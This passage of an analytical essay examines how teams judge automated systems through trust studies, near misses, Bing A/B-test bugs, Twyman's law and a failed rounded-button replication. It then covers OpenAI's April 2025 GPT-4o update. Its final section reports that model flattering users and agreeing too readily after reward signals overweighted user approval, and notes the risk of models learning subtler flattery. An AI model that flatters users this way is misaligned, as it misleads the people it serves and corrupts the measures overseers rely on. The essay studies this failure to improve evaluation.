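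The roughly three-to-one ratio that Yang and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence of bias. Average trust at the end was 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. These ratings are somewhat below the true rates, so people may have overreacted modestly to failures, though a trust rating isn't a probability. The simple rule also predicts that a failure should lower trust more when the aid is more reliable, but Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes.

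*Learning to Trust* (2026) lends some support to the idea that people respond to how informative a result is. Participants saw an AI's answers and its stated confidence, and the researchers fitted a model of how far each result moved participants' beliefs. When the AI was overconfident, general trust moved more after errors (a learning rate of 0.46) than after correct answers (0.29), which fits this idea because confident mistakes reveal overconfidence. In another condition, trust moved more after correct answers, and in two others the rates were closer to equal. If people simply reacted more strongly to bad news, errors should have had the larger effect in every condition.

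### Advice from language models

Much of the older research used simple aids that gave a number or pointed left or right, whereas people can debate answers with a language model. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first experiment, with 123 undergraduates, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth conversation tested how far participants still followed the model's advice.

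When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the wrong model 48% of the time and the right one 38%, though Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive in this condition. Reliance began high and fell only when people had evidence of errors, while a good record mostly preserved existing trust.

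That supports Logg and colleagues' finding that people are willing to take an algorithm's advice at the outset, and it fits Yang and colleagues' finding that successes add little to trust. It gives less support to the claim that people abandon machines faster than they abandon humans. In the fourth experiment, where participants did get feedback, they followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, and a record of good advice helped the models more than it helped the humans. But these advisers, unlike the admissions model, could explain and persuade, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

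Operators of live systems often lack such feedback, because correct labels arrive late or not at all. Their situation is then closer to that of the participants who got no feedback, and they may keep trusting a system that has been wrong for weeks.

People's trust changes in different ways even when they notice an error. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) coded users' reactions to different chatbot errors. After hallucinations (invented facts), about 18% of reactions expressed a loss of trust, 20% accepted that AI makes mistakes, and another 20% made trust conditional on future performance. After biased answers, 40% of reactions called the error minor and 19% called it major. A team that waits for complaints will hear from only some of these people.

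### When luck hides the failure

Yang and colleagues found that the same mistake by an automated aid reduced trust less when the final result was good. When participants had picked the right picture and the aid recommended the wrong one, trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed the aid and by 3.7 if they ignored it and got the trial right. The researchers call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result.

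Participants in that experiment rescued the result themselves, whereas in a near miss the good outcome depends on luck. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organisations learn from obvious failures but not from near misses, because they count these as successes. In their experiments, people gave managers credit for a good outcome that was partly due to chance. People who knew about earlier near misses also took greater risks themselves. Screenshots published by Dillon and Tinsley show that in the second experiment both groups saw data on past failures, and only one group read an extra paragraph about near misses. They distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and attribute the riskier choices to people feeling less danger.

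The two researchers and Matthew Cronin later extended the work to decisions about hurricanes and deep-water drilling. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes their conclusion that people underestimate later dangers when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. People who see the same event as a disaster that almost happened may become more cautious.

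Near misses can therefore raise operators' trust, unlike visible errors, which lower it. Suppose an AI agent deletes a set of customer records, and an engineer happens to have copied them an hour earlier. No customer loses anything, complaints don't rise, and the team's record for the month looks excellent. If that fault causes harm one time in ten, five occurrences have a 59% chance of harming no one (0.9⁵). A team that counts only harms would probably have a clean record and might grow more confident after each near miss, even though counting faults would have given it five warnings.

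Suppose a fault has happened five times without causing harm, and nobody knows how often it does cause harm. The five harmless outcomes are mild evidence that it does so less than half the time, but they are no evidence that the fault itself is rare. This is one reason to log the deletion itself as a shortfall, whatever happened to the data afterwards.

### From students to operators

Almost everyone in these studies was a student or an online worker. The average age was between 21 and 24 among the laboratory participants in *Algorithm Aversion*, 23 in the memory experiment, and about 22 among the undergraduates who talked to a language model. Participants typically used an unfamiliar aid in a single session, for a few dollars or course credit. They could not read its logs, fix it or ask a colleague about it, and nobody would hold them responsible for it later.

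Studies of such people can show that a tendency exists, but they are a much poorer guide to how strong it is in a team that sees thousands of results a day and compares them with a written threshold. Some of the effects may even be reversed. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion is strongest among people whose own forecasts the algorithm would replace. Engineers who have spent months building a model are in nearly the opposite position, and they might defend it after an error that would put an outsider off.

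The little evidence on professionals does not show that expertise solves the problem. Logg and colleagues tested 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 online participants. Both groups forecast events such as Britain's formal notice to leave the European Union. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the online participants' because they ignored most of it. However, they were experts in world affairs and had no experience of running the algorithm. In the later near-miss studies, the effect appeared among people with different amounts of real experience of the hazards, so it is the finding here most likely to apply to trained staff.

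### Expecting to be judged in hindsight

Operators also differ from volunteers because somebody may review their decisions later. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, model a person who expects such a review. The person first settles which options will be available, then receives private information, then picks an option. Afterwards the truth comes out, and a reviewer compares the choice with whatever would have been best. The scrutiny cost is

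*K* × (value of the best available option, knowing the truth − value of the option chosen),

where *K* is the intensity of the scrutiny. The reviewer may be unable to reconstruct what the person knew at the time, so a sensible choice can still look bad. A lucky one costs nothing, however poor the reasoning behind it, because the gap is zero whenever the chosen option turns out to be the best.

Their example is a physician whose patient is equally likely to be one of two types.

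| Treatment | Value for type 1 | Value for type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 10 | 1 |
| Standard | 5 | 6 |
| Experimental | 14 | −2.5 |

After a report, the chance of type 1 will be either 60% or 40%, with equal probability. With only the first two treatments available, the physician uses the established one after a favourable report, worth 6.4 on average, and the standard one after an unfavourable report, worth 5.6, for an overall average of 6. With perfect hindsight, she would have got 10 for one type and 6 for the other, an average of 8. The expected gap is 2, so these options are worth 6 − 2*K* to her.

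Adding the experimental treatment raises the value after a favourable report to 7.4 and the overall average to 6.5. But it also raises the average under perfect hindsight to 10, so the gap grows to 3.5 and the set of treatments that includes it is worth 6.5 − 3.5*K*. If *K* is greater than one-third, the physician would rather not have the experimental treatment available, even though it would help her patients on average.

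Once the options are fixed, scrutiny does not change which one she picks, because every option has the same hindsight benchmark. Scrutiny also does not change the earlier rollback threshold, *R*/(*R*+*L*), where *L* is the loss from a missed harm and *R* is the loss from a needless rollback. It multiplies both losses by 1+*K*, which cancels out.

That result depends on reviewers criticising both mistakes equally, and they may not. After a rollback, usually nobody learns how the withdrawn version would have performed, whereas a harmful version left running leads to complaints and a postmortem. Cheung and Wang do not work through this case, but adapting their formula to reviewers who criticise only missed harms gives a rollback threshold of *R*/(*R*+(1+*K*)*L*). With *L* equal to *R* and *K* equal to 1, the threshold falls from 50% to 33%, and the engineer starts rolling back versions that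 are probably fine.

Cheung and Wang do not test their theoretical model on data of their own. Its most useful implication for operators is that a manager who expects hindsight criticism may explore many ideas before a decision but keep the rejected experiments off the formal record, where a reviewer could later point to one that would have worked. Legal protection can also distort decisions. In the medical example, protecting doctors who follow a guideline may reduce needless tests but push too many patients towards the protected treatment. Similarly, if an AI company excuses engineers whenever they follow the written rollback procedure, they could stop proposing anything else.

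## Two Bing search experiments with suspiciously good numbers

The volunteers in those experiments had little to lose by trusting a system too much, but a company can lose customers. Two unusually well-documented cases of results that looked too good come from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, where A/B tests showed revenue rising far more than anyone expected. The first increase was caused by a bug that made the search results worse, and the second by a good idea. Both cases concern web search and advertising rather than language models, but a team that runs an AI product faces the same decision when a number jumps.

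### A bug that raised revenue by 30%

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Bing experiment in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's executives had made query share (Bing's share of all searches) and revenue per search two of their main long-term goals, and many project teams had incentives to raise them. If an engineer had proposed the bug as a feature, both increases would have seemed to support it.

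The measurements were correct. People who didn't find what they wanted searched again, and the ads looked more relevant beside bad results, so people clicked more of them. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses its customers.

They looked for a better measure by breaking the monthly number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

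A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity.

| Part | What it means in an A/B test | Which way it should go |
|---|---|---|
| Users per month | The experiment's design fixes it | Neither |
| Sessions per user | Whether people come back | Up |
| Queries per session | How much searching a task takes, or how soon people give up | Down, if they still finish the task |

Suppose a user normally has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries in total. Bad results might cut that to 9 sessions but raise the queries in each to 2.5. The total would then be 22.5, an increase of 12.5%, even though the user visits less often.

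Those figures are invented, and Kohavi and colleagues don't report how the bug affected sessions per user. Another Bing experiment gives some support to their claim that bad results drive people away. In that experiment, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and three months later those groups of users had still not fully returned to their earlier levels.

Microsoft made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging Bing experiments, and the 2012 paper advises against judging them on queries or revenue alone. Those two measures are sensitive but misleading. Sessions per user is more meaningful, but much harder for an experiment to change. Most metrics also become more precise as an experiment runs longer, but sessions per user hardly does, because the differences between users grow faster than the average.

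A team that counts messages per chatbot conversation could make the same mistake, since people may also write more when the answers are bad. Positive user feedback can mislead in other ways too.

### An alert for too much revenue

In 2012 a Bing employee suggested lengthening ad headlines by adding the first line of the ad's text. The idea sat in the backlog for more than six months, until a developer tried it because the code was easy to write. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of the 2020 book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* by Ron Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu, describes the case.

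A few hours after the A/B test began, an automatic alert went off because revenue was too high. An alarm set only for falls in revenue would not have gone off. According to the book, these "too good to be true" alerts usually indicate a serious bug, such as recording each payment twice or showing only ads on the page.

This time the gain was real. Revenue rose by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the main measures of user experience did not get significantly worse. Microsoft repeated the experiment several times over a long period.

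The bug raised revenue more than the other change did. Both revenue figures were accurate, so an audit of the payment records would have found nothing wrong with either. To tell the two changes apart, the team had to look at what users were getting and whether the other metrics had gotten worse.

The extra checking was cheap. With the change worth $100 million a year, each day of delay cost about $270,000, so a week would have cost about $2 million. The six months it spent in the backlog had already cost around $50 million, though nobody could have known that at the time.

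An engineer who receives such an alert should still expect to find a bug. Bing runs over 10,000 experiments a year, and a simple change produces a gain this large only once every few years.

### Twyman's law and the arithmetic behind it

Experimenters call this rule Twyman's law. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014) state it in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* as "Any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong!" It is named after William Anthony Twyman, who measured radio and television audiences in Britain. He apparently never wrote the law down, according to *Twyman's Law and Experimentation Trustworthiness* (2020), another chapter of the book.

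Part of the law follows from how rare large improvements are. Let *π* be the share of ideas that really work. Suppose a test detects 80% of them, and 5% of the useless ideas also pass by chance. The probability that a significant result is real is then

0.8*π* / (0.8*π* + 0.05(1−*π*)).

About a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve. At that success rate, a statistically significant result has an 89% chance of being real. But Kohavi and colleagues estimate that only about one Bing experiment in 500 is a breakthrough, and at that rate the chance is only 3.1%.

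False positives are common even among ordinary results. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* examined 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform and estimated that 18% to 25% of the results significant at the 5% level came from changes with no effect. The rate was this high mainly because about 70% of the effects tested were truly zero.

The same reasoning applies to the size of an effect. Suppose the true effects of Bing's changes on sessions per user follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25%. One test then shows an improvement of 2.0%, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 1.02%. That is just enough to be significant. The best estimate of the true effect combines the measurement with what the team knows about earlier changes:

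2.0% × 0.25² / (0.25² + 1.02²) ≈ 0.11%.

Statisticians call this shrinkage. The chance error has about 17 times the variance of the true effects, so the measurement gets only about 6% of the weight. Under these assumptions, the change still has about a one-in-three chance of doing harm.

The 0.25% and the 2.0% come from an example in the 2014 paper. The paper gives no standard error, and the 1.02% is an assumption that makes the result barely significant. If the standard error were 0.1%, luck would no longer be a good explanation, and the formula would give an estimate of 1.7%. But a true effect of that size should almost never occur if the bell curve is right. Kohavi and colleagues point out that 2.0% is eight standard deviations from the average, which has a probability of about one in a million billion. When they see a number like that, they start looking for the bug.

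An implausible gain is probably due to luck if the test is noisy, and probably due to a fault if the test is precise. Kohavi (2022) recommends requiring stronger evidence for surprising results, and repeating the test and combining the new runs with the first. These steps guard against luck, but a permanent fault would affect every run, so someone also has to inspect the system.

The headline test shows that very large real gains, though rare, are more common than the bell curve predicts for an eight-standard-deviation result. A team that applied the formula mechanically might have dismissed one of the best ideas in Bing's history.

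### What the bugs looked like

The 2014 paper describes several gains that proved false when Microsoft investigated them. One experiment on MSN, Microsoft's web portal, improved the suggestions shown as people typed a search. The number of searches MSN sent to Bing rose dramatically, but the new code turned out to be issuing two searches whenever a user picked a suggestion.

In another experiment, extra code made Bing slightly slower when people clicked on a result, yet the number of clicks went up. The team knew that slower pages normally reduce clicks, so it investigated. A browser records a click by sending a small message to the server, and some browsers cancel the message when the user leaves the page. Safari sometimes lost more than 50% of these messages. The delay gave more messages time to arrive, so Bing was recording more clicks without necessarily getting any more. Internet Explorer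 didn't cancel the messages, so if clicks rise only in the other browsers, the recording has probably changed.

A similar gain built up slowly at Bing in 2013, as it moved over several months to a new network of servers for delivering its pages. During the move, several teams reported that people were using their features more and abandoning fewer searches. When Microsoft measured the new network's effect, it found that the share of clicks going unrecorded had fallen by more than 60% in some browsers, which accounted for much of the apparent progress.

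Twyman's law helps only when a figure looks odd, and an alert for implausibly large gains would probably have missed this improvement. It arrived gradually, and Bing was making many real improvements in the same months, so each team had a reasonable explanation for its good numbers.

These examples also come from investigations that succeeded. Nobody knows how many false gains Microsoft never found.

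### Doubting losses as well as gains

If the same noisy test shows a fall of 2.0%, the formula gives a best estimate of −0.11%. Shrinkage depends on the size of the result and the noise in the test, not on the result's sign, as long as the true effects centre on zero. A team therefore can't cite statistical error as its reason for retesting the loss but shipping the gain.

Accurate measurements can mislead in either direction too. Microsoft Office Online once tested a new page design using clicks on purchase links as a proxy for sales, which were hard to track. Clicks per user fell by 64%. The drop was shocking enough that people investigated and realised the new page showed the price. Fewer people clicked, but those who did were much more likely to buy. The drop in clicks therefore exaggerated the damage, the reverse of what happened with the Bing bug.

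A small programming error can make it impossible for customers to check out, as Kohavi and colleagues note, but few errors of that size can make customers buy much more. Large real losses are therefore probably more common than large real gains, so a fall of 2% deserves somewhat less doubt than a rise of 2%.

In practice, teams seem to do the opposite. Kohavi, Xu and their co-authors write in the 2014 paper that people "resist and question negative results" for a new feature and look for the cause, whereas with a positive result "the inclination is to celebrate". They were drawing on their work on thousands of experiments at companies including Microsoft, Amazon and LinkedIn, but they did not count how often teams checked each kind of result. On their web page for the paper, they quote an anonymous reviewer who liked it but called its evidence anecdotal.

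In Statsig's *experimentation meetup with ronny kohavi*, Kohavi later listed celebrating too early first among the common mistakes he sees. He said that a 10% improvement in key metrics is wrong nine times out of ten, though this is an expert's rough estimate from an interview.

People who question a bad result don't always check it properly. The 2012 paper shows a graph from a test in which both groups saw exactly the same version, yet the measured effect started below zero and improved steadily for four days. A hopeful owner might conclude from such a graph that users were getting used to a new feature and that it would soon be ahead. The first days of an experiment contain little data, so the result often starts too high or too low and then moves towards the true value. Kohavi and colleagues admit that such trends fooled them several times.

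*p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) studied 2,101 commercial experiments whose owners could follow the results every day. About 73% of the experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. Results go up and down by chance, so someone who stops as soon as they look good will often catch a lucky high. Stopping then means accepting good news too soon, but the study doesn't show that the same people would have investigated a loss more carefully.

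### Rounded buttons

In a recent dispute, outsiders did check a surprisingly good result. In 2023 Dipayan Biswas, Annika Abell and Roger Chacko reported in the *Journal of Consumer Research* that people click more on buttons with rounded corners. They found a 55% increase in an A/B test on a company's website.

Ron Kohavi and several colleagues didn't believe it. In their experience, changes to a website typically move a metric by less than 1% and rarely by more than 2% or 3%. Before they had any results of their own, they asked 87 people with A/B testing experience to guess the effect of rounding the corners. The median guess was 0.1% and the highest was 8.2%.

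They then ran three much larger tests, one at the theme park SeaWorld Orlando and two at shops owned by the Norwegian retailer Coop. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues published the results in *Power Analysis is Essential* in March 2026.

| Test | Size | Click rate, square | Click rate, rounded | Relative change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 919 visits | 7.19% | 11.18% | +55% | 0.037 |
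| SeaWorld Orlando | 2.90 million users | 47.13% | 47.21% | +0.16% | 0.20 |
| Obs-BYGG (Coop) | 2.25 million users | 5.43% | 5.45% | +0.29% | 0.60 |
| Obs (Coop) | 1.95 million users | 10.07% | 10.14% | +0.73% | 0.09 |

None of the new results is statistically significant. Together they give an increase of 0.21% (p = 0.08), so the original estimate was more than 250 times as large. Rounded corners may still help very slightly, since even the SeaWorld test had only a 39% chance of detecting a 0.21% improvement.

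The original percentages correspond to 53 clicks on the rounded button and 32 on the square one, from groups of similar size. With so few clicks, the increase had to be roughly 50% to count as significant. If the true improvement was 2%, Kohavi and colleagues calculate that a significant result would exaggerate it by a factor of about 28 on average. This exaggeration is known as the winner's curse, and it is why small experiments regularly produce impressive results.

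The new tests changed different buttons from the original. The original test used a "Contact Us" button on the website of a startup that no longer exists. The Norwegian tests changed only the "add to cart" button, and SeaWorld changed buttons throughout its site. Rounding may matter more for some buttons than for others, but that seems unlikely to explain a difference this large. Two smaller tests by the firm Evidoo also found increases below 1%.

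*Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports eight large tests of four other popular design ideas, including rounded buttons and faster pages. All eight effects were substantially smaller than earlier claimed. Only two were statistically significant in the expected direction, and one was in the opposite direction.

Kohavi and his co-authors were sceptical because they knew what effects of this kind usually look like, and they had no stake in the buttons. A bad result can also prompt scepticism. The Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia, once tested rounded corners on its donation box and got an estimated effect of −15%. Its staff found that implausible and asked an outside statistician for help. He noticed that the two groups were the wrong sizes. A bug had let the rounded group's share of the data drift between 50% and 100%.

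A separate study of Google ads in the 2023 article had a similar problem. Biswas and colleagues presented it as further evidence for rounded shapes. The ads were supposed to appear equally often, but the rounded ones appeared 65,495 times and the sharp-cornered ones 83,331 times. Biswas and colleagues disclosed that Google had not assigned people to the ads at random, but they still published the study as a field experiment. Wikimedia discovered its uneven groups because the result looked terrible.

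## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version had done well in tests, although a few in-house experts thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw it four days after the release because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

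The fullest account of the decision is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a postmortem that the company published a week after the release. OpenAI is frank about the mistake but doesn't give test scores or the number of experts who objected. A second account, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), is a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

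### What went into the update

OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one updated model. In the last stage of training, the model answers sample prompts, and several reward signals score each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the relative weights of the signals shape how the finished model behaves.

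The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, among other things. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings carry a share *w* of the total weight, the honest answer leads by

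0.3(1−*w*) − 0.4*w* = 0.3 − 0.7*w*.

Training starts to favour the flattering answer over the honest one once *w*, the weight on user ratings, passes 43%. A single change that moves 15% of the weight to user ratings leaves the honest answer well ahead, so a team that tested three such changes separately would have found nothing wrong, even though together they bring *w* to 45%.

OpenAI has not published the model's weights, and newer data or memory would affect the model in other ways. The company said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI explanation from 29 April, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries similarly report that the training gave too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

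Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects the thumbs-up ratings in particular. People press thumbs-down out of frustration, but he has long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, which is how ChatGPT's ratings work.

### What each check found

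OpenAI describes four kinds of check before a release.

| Check | Result for the April update | Why it could miss sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | No launch test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Among the best of the candidate versions | They mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| A/B test on a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model | Flattery can raise approval and use |
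| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model felt slightly off | It produced an impression and no score |

OpenAI used thumbs ratings both as a reward in training and as a measure of success in A/B tests. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery should therefore do well in those tests. As with the Bing bug that raised revenue, accurate measurements could show an improvement even though the product had become worse.

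Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that the update, known inside the company as HH, was one of a handful of candidates. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. If users like flattery, a team that picks the candidate they like best will tend to pick a flattering one.

The two accounts differ on what the experts noticed. OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team raised the problem in conversation but not in its formal test reports.

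A named problem is easier to follow up than a vague unease because people can count how often it occurs. Suppose unearned flattery appeared in 10% of the old version's answers and 20% of the new version's. Reading about 200 answers from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5% level. A few people could do that in a day or two.

OpenAI did not describe any such count. It said it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

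Subjective flags can be quite informative, though. If one update in ten has a serious fault, and experts feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the others, their unease raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 25%. If a faulty model would win the A/B test as often as a good one, the test result doesn't change that figure. By the rollback rule given earlier, *R*/(*R*+*L*), a 25% chance justifies holding back the update whenever a bad launch does more than three times as much harm as a needless delay. That condition seems easy to meet when 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

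### From release to rollback

OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its *Model Release Notes* for 25 April mentioned "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". The chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

Users complained almost at once. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use, its internal signals and user feedback. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected.

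Late on Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This was quick but could only reduce the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports a comment by the former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin that sycophancy learned in training is embedded in the model's weights, so a prompt can't simply switch it off.

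OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday 28 April. It took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Free users had the older version by Tuesday morning, and Altman said paying users would follow later that day.

The first fix came about three days after the rollout began, and the whole episode lasted about five days. That was faster than some of Anthropic's later rollbacks. OpenAI has not said what its usage figures looked like that weekend. If they were still good, the company gave complaints more weight than good figures, which it had declined to do a few days earlier when its own staff objected.

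The rollback also didn't remove all the sycophancy. OpenAI returned to a version from late March called GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries count among the updates that Altman had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". The company didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. GG was presumably also the baseline when OpenAI tested HH, which would have made HH look less unusual than it was.

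### Unequal scrutiny or a missing measure

One explanation for the launch is that OpenAI accepted good numbers that it would have investigated if they had been bad. The postmortem offers some support for this. OpenAI launched because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It framed the question as whether to withhold the update, so launching was the default and the doubters had to argue against it. One lesson OpenAI drew was to be "critical of metrics that conflict with qualitative testing". The postmortem also doesn't mention any attempt before the launch to find out why users liked the model so much, although it is short and may have left that out.

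The other explanation is that OpenAI lacked the right measure and trusted numbers over judgement. The postmortem is much more direct about this. OpenAI wrote that it had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, that its offline evaluations weren't "broad or deep enough", and that its A/B tests lacked the right signals. It was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the launch process.

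Outside commentators mostly took this second view. Lambert argues that researchers and engineers are trained to improve measurable scores, so they naturally trust those scores over gut feeling. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, Willison (2025) writes that the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts.

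If companies examined all bad news more closely than good news, as the theory of unequal scrutiny holds, OpenAI would have pursued the experts' objection. Instead, it gave the objection less weight than the good news. The theory fits this case only if it is limited to bad numbers and does not cover bad impressions.

An earlier episode doesn't fit the theory well either. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them as nobody ever had. Although the emails seemed to be praise, Altman asked several colleagues to look into the matter.

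Still, the lack of a sycophancy measure doesn't fully explain the launch. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and OpenAI had recently listed sycophancy among the behaviours ChatGPT should avoid. If the three employees are right about the Slack channel, people at OpenAI had also identified the problem before the launch. Someone could have made a crude measure by reading conversations, and perhaps would have if the A/B test had gone badly.

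OpenAI's handling of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, looks like a useful comparison. In June 2025, the company rolled back an update meant to improve the length of the model's answers, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. But those flags came after the launch, and OpenAI had just been through the embarrassing failure of the GPT-4o update. It is also unclear from the release note whether anyone investigated the flags before the rollback, so the quick response doesn't show that OpenAI checked them carefully.

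People disagree about motives too. Lambert had talked to people who train model behaviour at several laboratories, and he wrote that they weren't thinking about user retention at all. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT's product team had come to treat the share of people returning daily or weekly as an important measure. Both accounts may be accurate but describe different teams. A team trying to raise a number has an obvious reason not to question it when it rises, but applying this to OpenAI is an inference, because neither source observed it there.

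The published evidence better supports the explanation that OpenAI lacked a measure that would have caught the problem, mainly because OpenAI said so itself. This doesn't rule out unequal scrutiny. Lambert raises the possibility that the new version was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, an audit of the A/B test would have found no error, and only a new measure would have helped.

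An investigator would need a log of every version OpenAI tested, including unreleased ones, to tell whether staff scrutinized bad A/B results more than good ones or simply trusted the numbers. The log would have to include the A/B results, the experts' opinions, what staff checked after seeing the results, and the final decision. The most informative cases would be versions that the experts liked but that did badly in the A/B test. Both explanations predict that OpenAI would reject most of these, so the decisions alone wouldn't settle the question. If scrutiny was unequal, staff should have rerun tests and read conversations more often after bad results than after good ones. If they simply trusted the numbers, they should have rejected these versions with as little inquiry as they gave HH, the version OpenAI released in April.

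Five major GPT-4o updates in a year would be too few for a firm answer, so the log would have to include smaller experiments. Some of these records may eventually become public. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has done since

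OpenAI's most important promise was to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so based on indirect measures or "qualitative signals", even if the A/B test and other metrics were favourable. Under that rule, the experts' unease about HH could have been enough to block its launch.

OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and test more thoroughly whether models follow its published rules for their behaviour. In some cases, it planned to have volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release. It promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

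OpenAI first improved how it measured sycophancy. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, OpenAI examined a random sample of answers and found that sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Nobody reported a count of this kind for HH. These reductions imply that the GPT-4o version still in use had been sycophantic three to four times as often as its replacement.

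The company made these measurements itself, and training on a score can make the score less trustworthy. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, calls the reduction a large improvement in the short term but warns that such training could teach models to flatter people in ways they don't notice. Grading a sample of live conversations offers some protection against this, provided the graders can recognise subtle flattery.

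In October 2025 the company introduced further tests, including one for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. The same month, some users complained that GPT-5 felt cold. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, the same kind of metric that had made HH look good.

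Sycophancy scores are harder to find in 2026. The safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm but gives no score for sycophancy. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) advertises a model that offers a correction "when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful", but includes no figures to support this. OpenAI may still run the evaluation privately, but outsiders can't tell whether the improvement has lasted.

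OpenAI has kept its promise to announce updates better than its promise to list their known limitations. Its release notes describe even small changes of tone, such as a March 2026 update to reduce teasing phrases at the end of answers. A voice update in June 2025 came with a list of known limitations, but the notes for five updates to ChatGPT's tone or style between January and May 2026 list none.

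The release notes up to August 2026 don't show that OpenAI has blocked a launch because experts disliked a model with good metrics. A blocked launch wouldn't normally appear there, so this is weak evidence that it has never happened. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of a model. The company presents it as one of its protections for a model with dangerous hacking abilities, a very different concern from a personality that feels slightly off.

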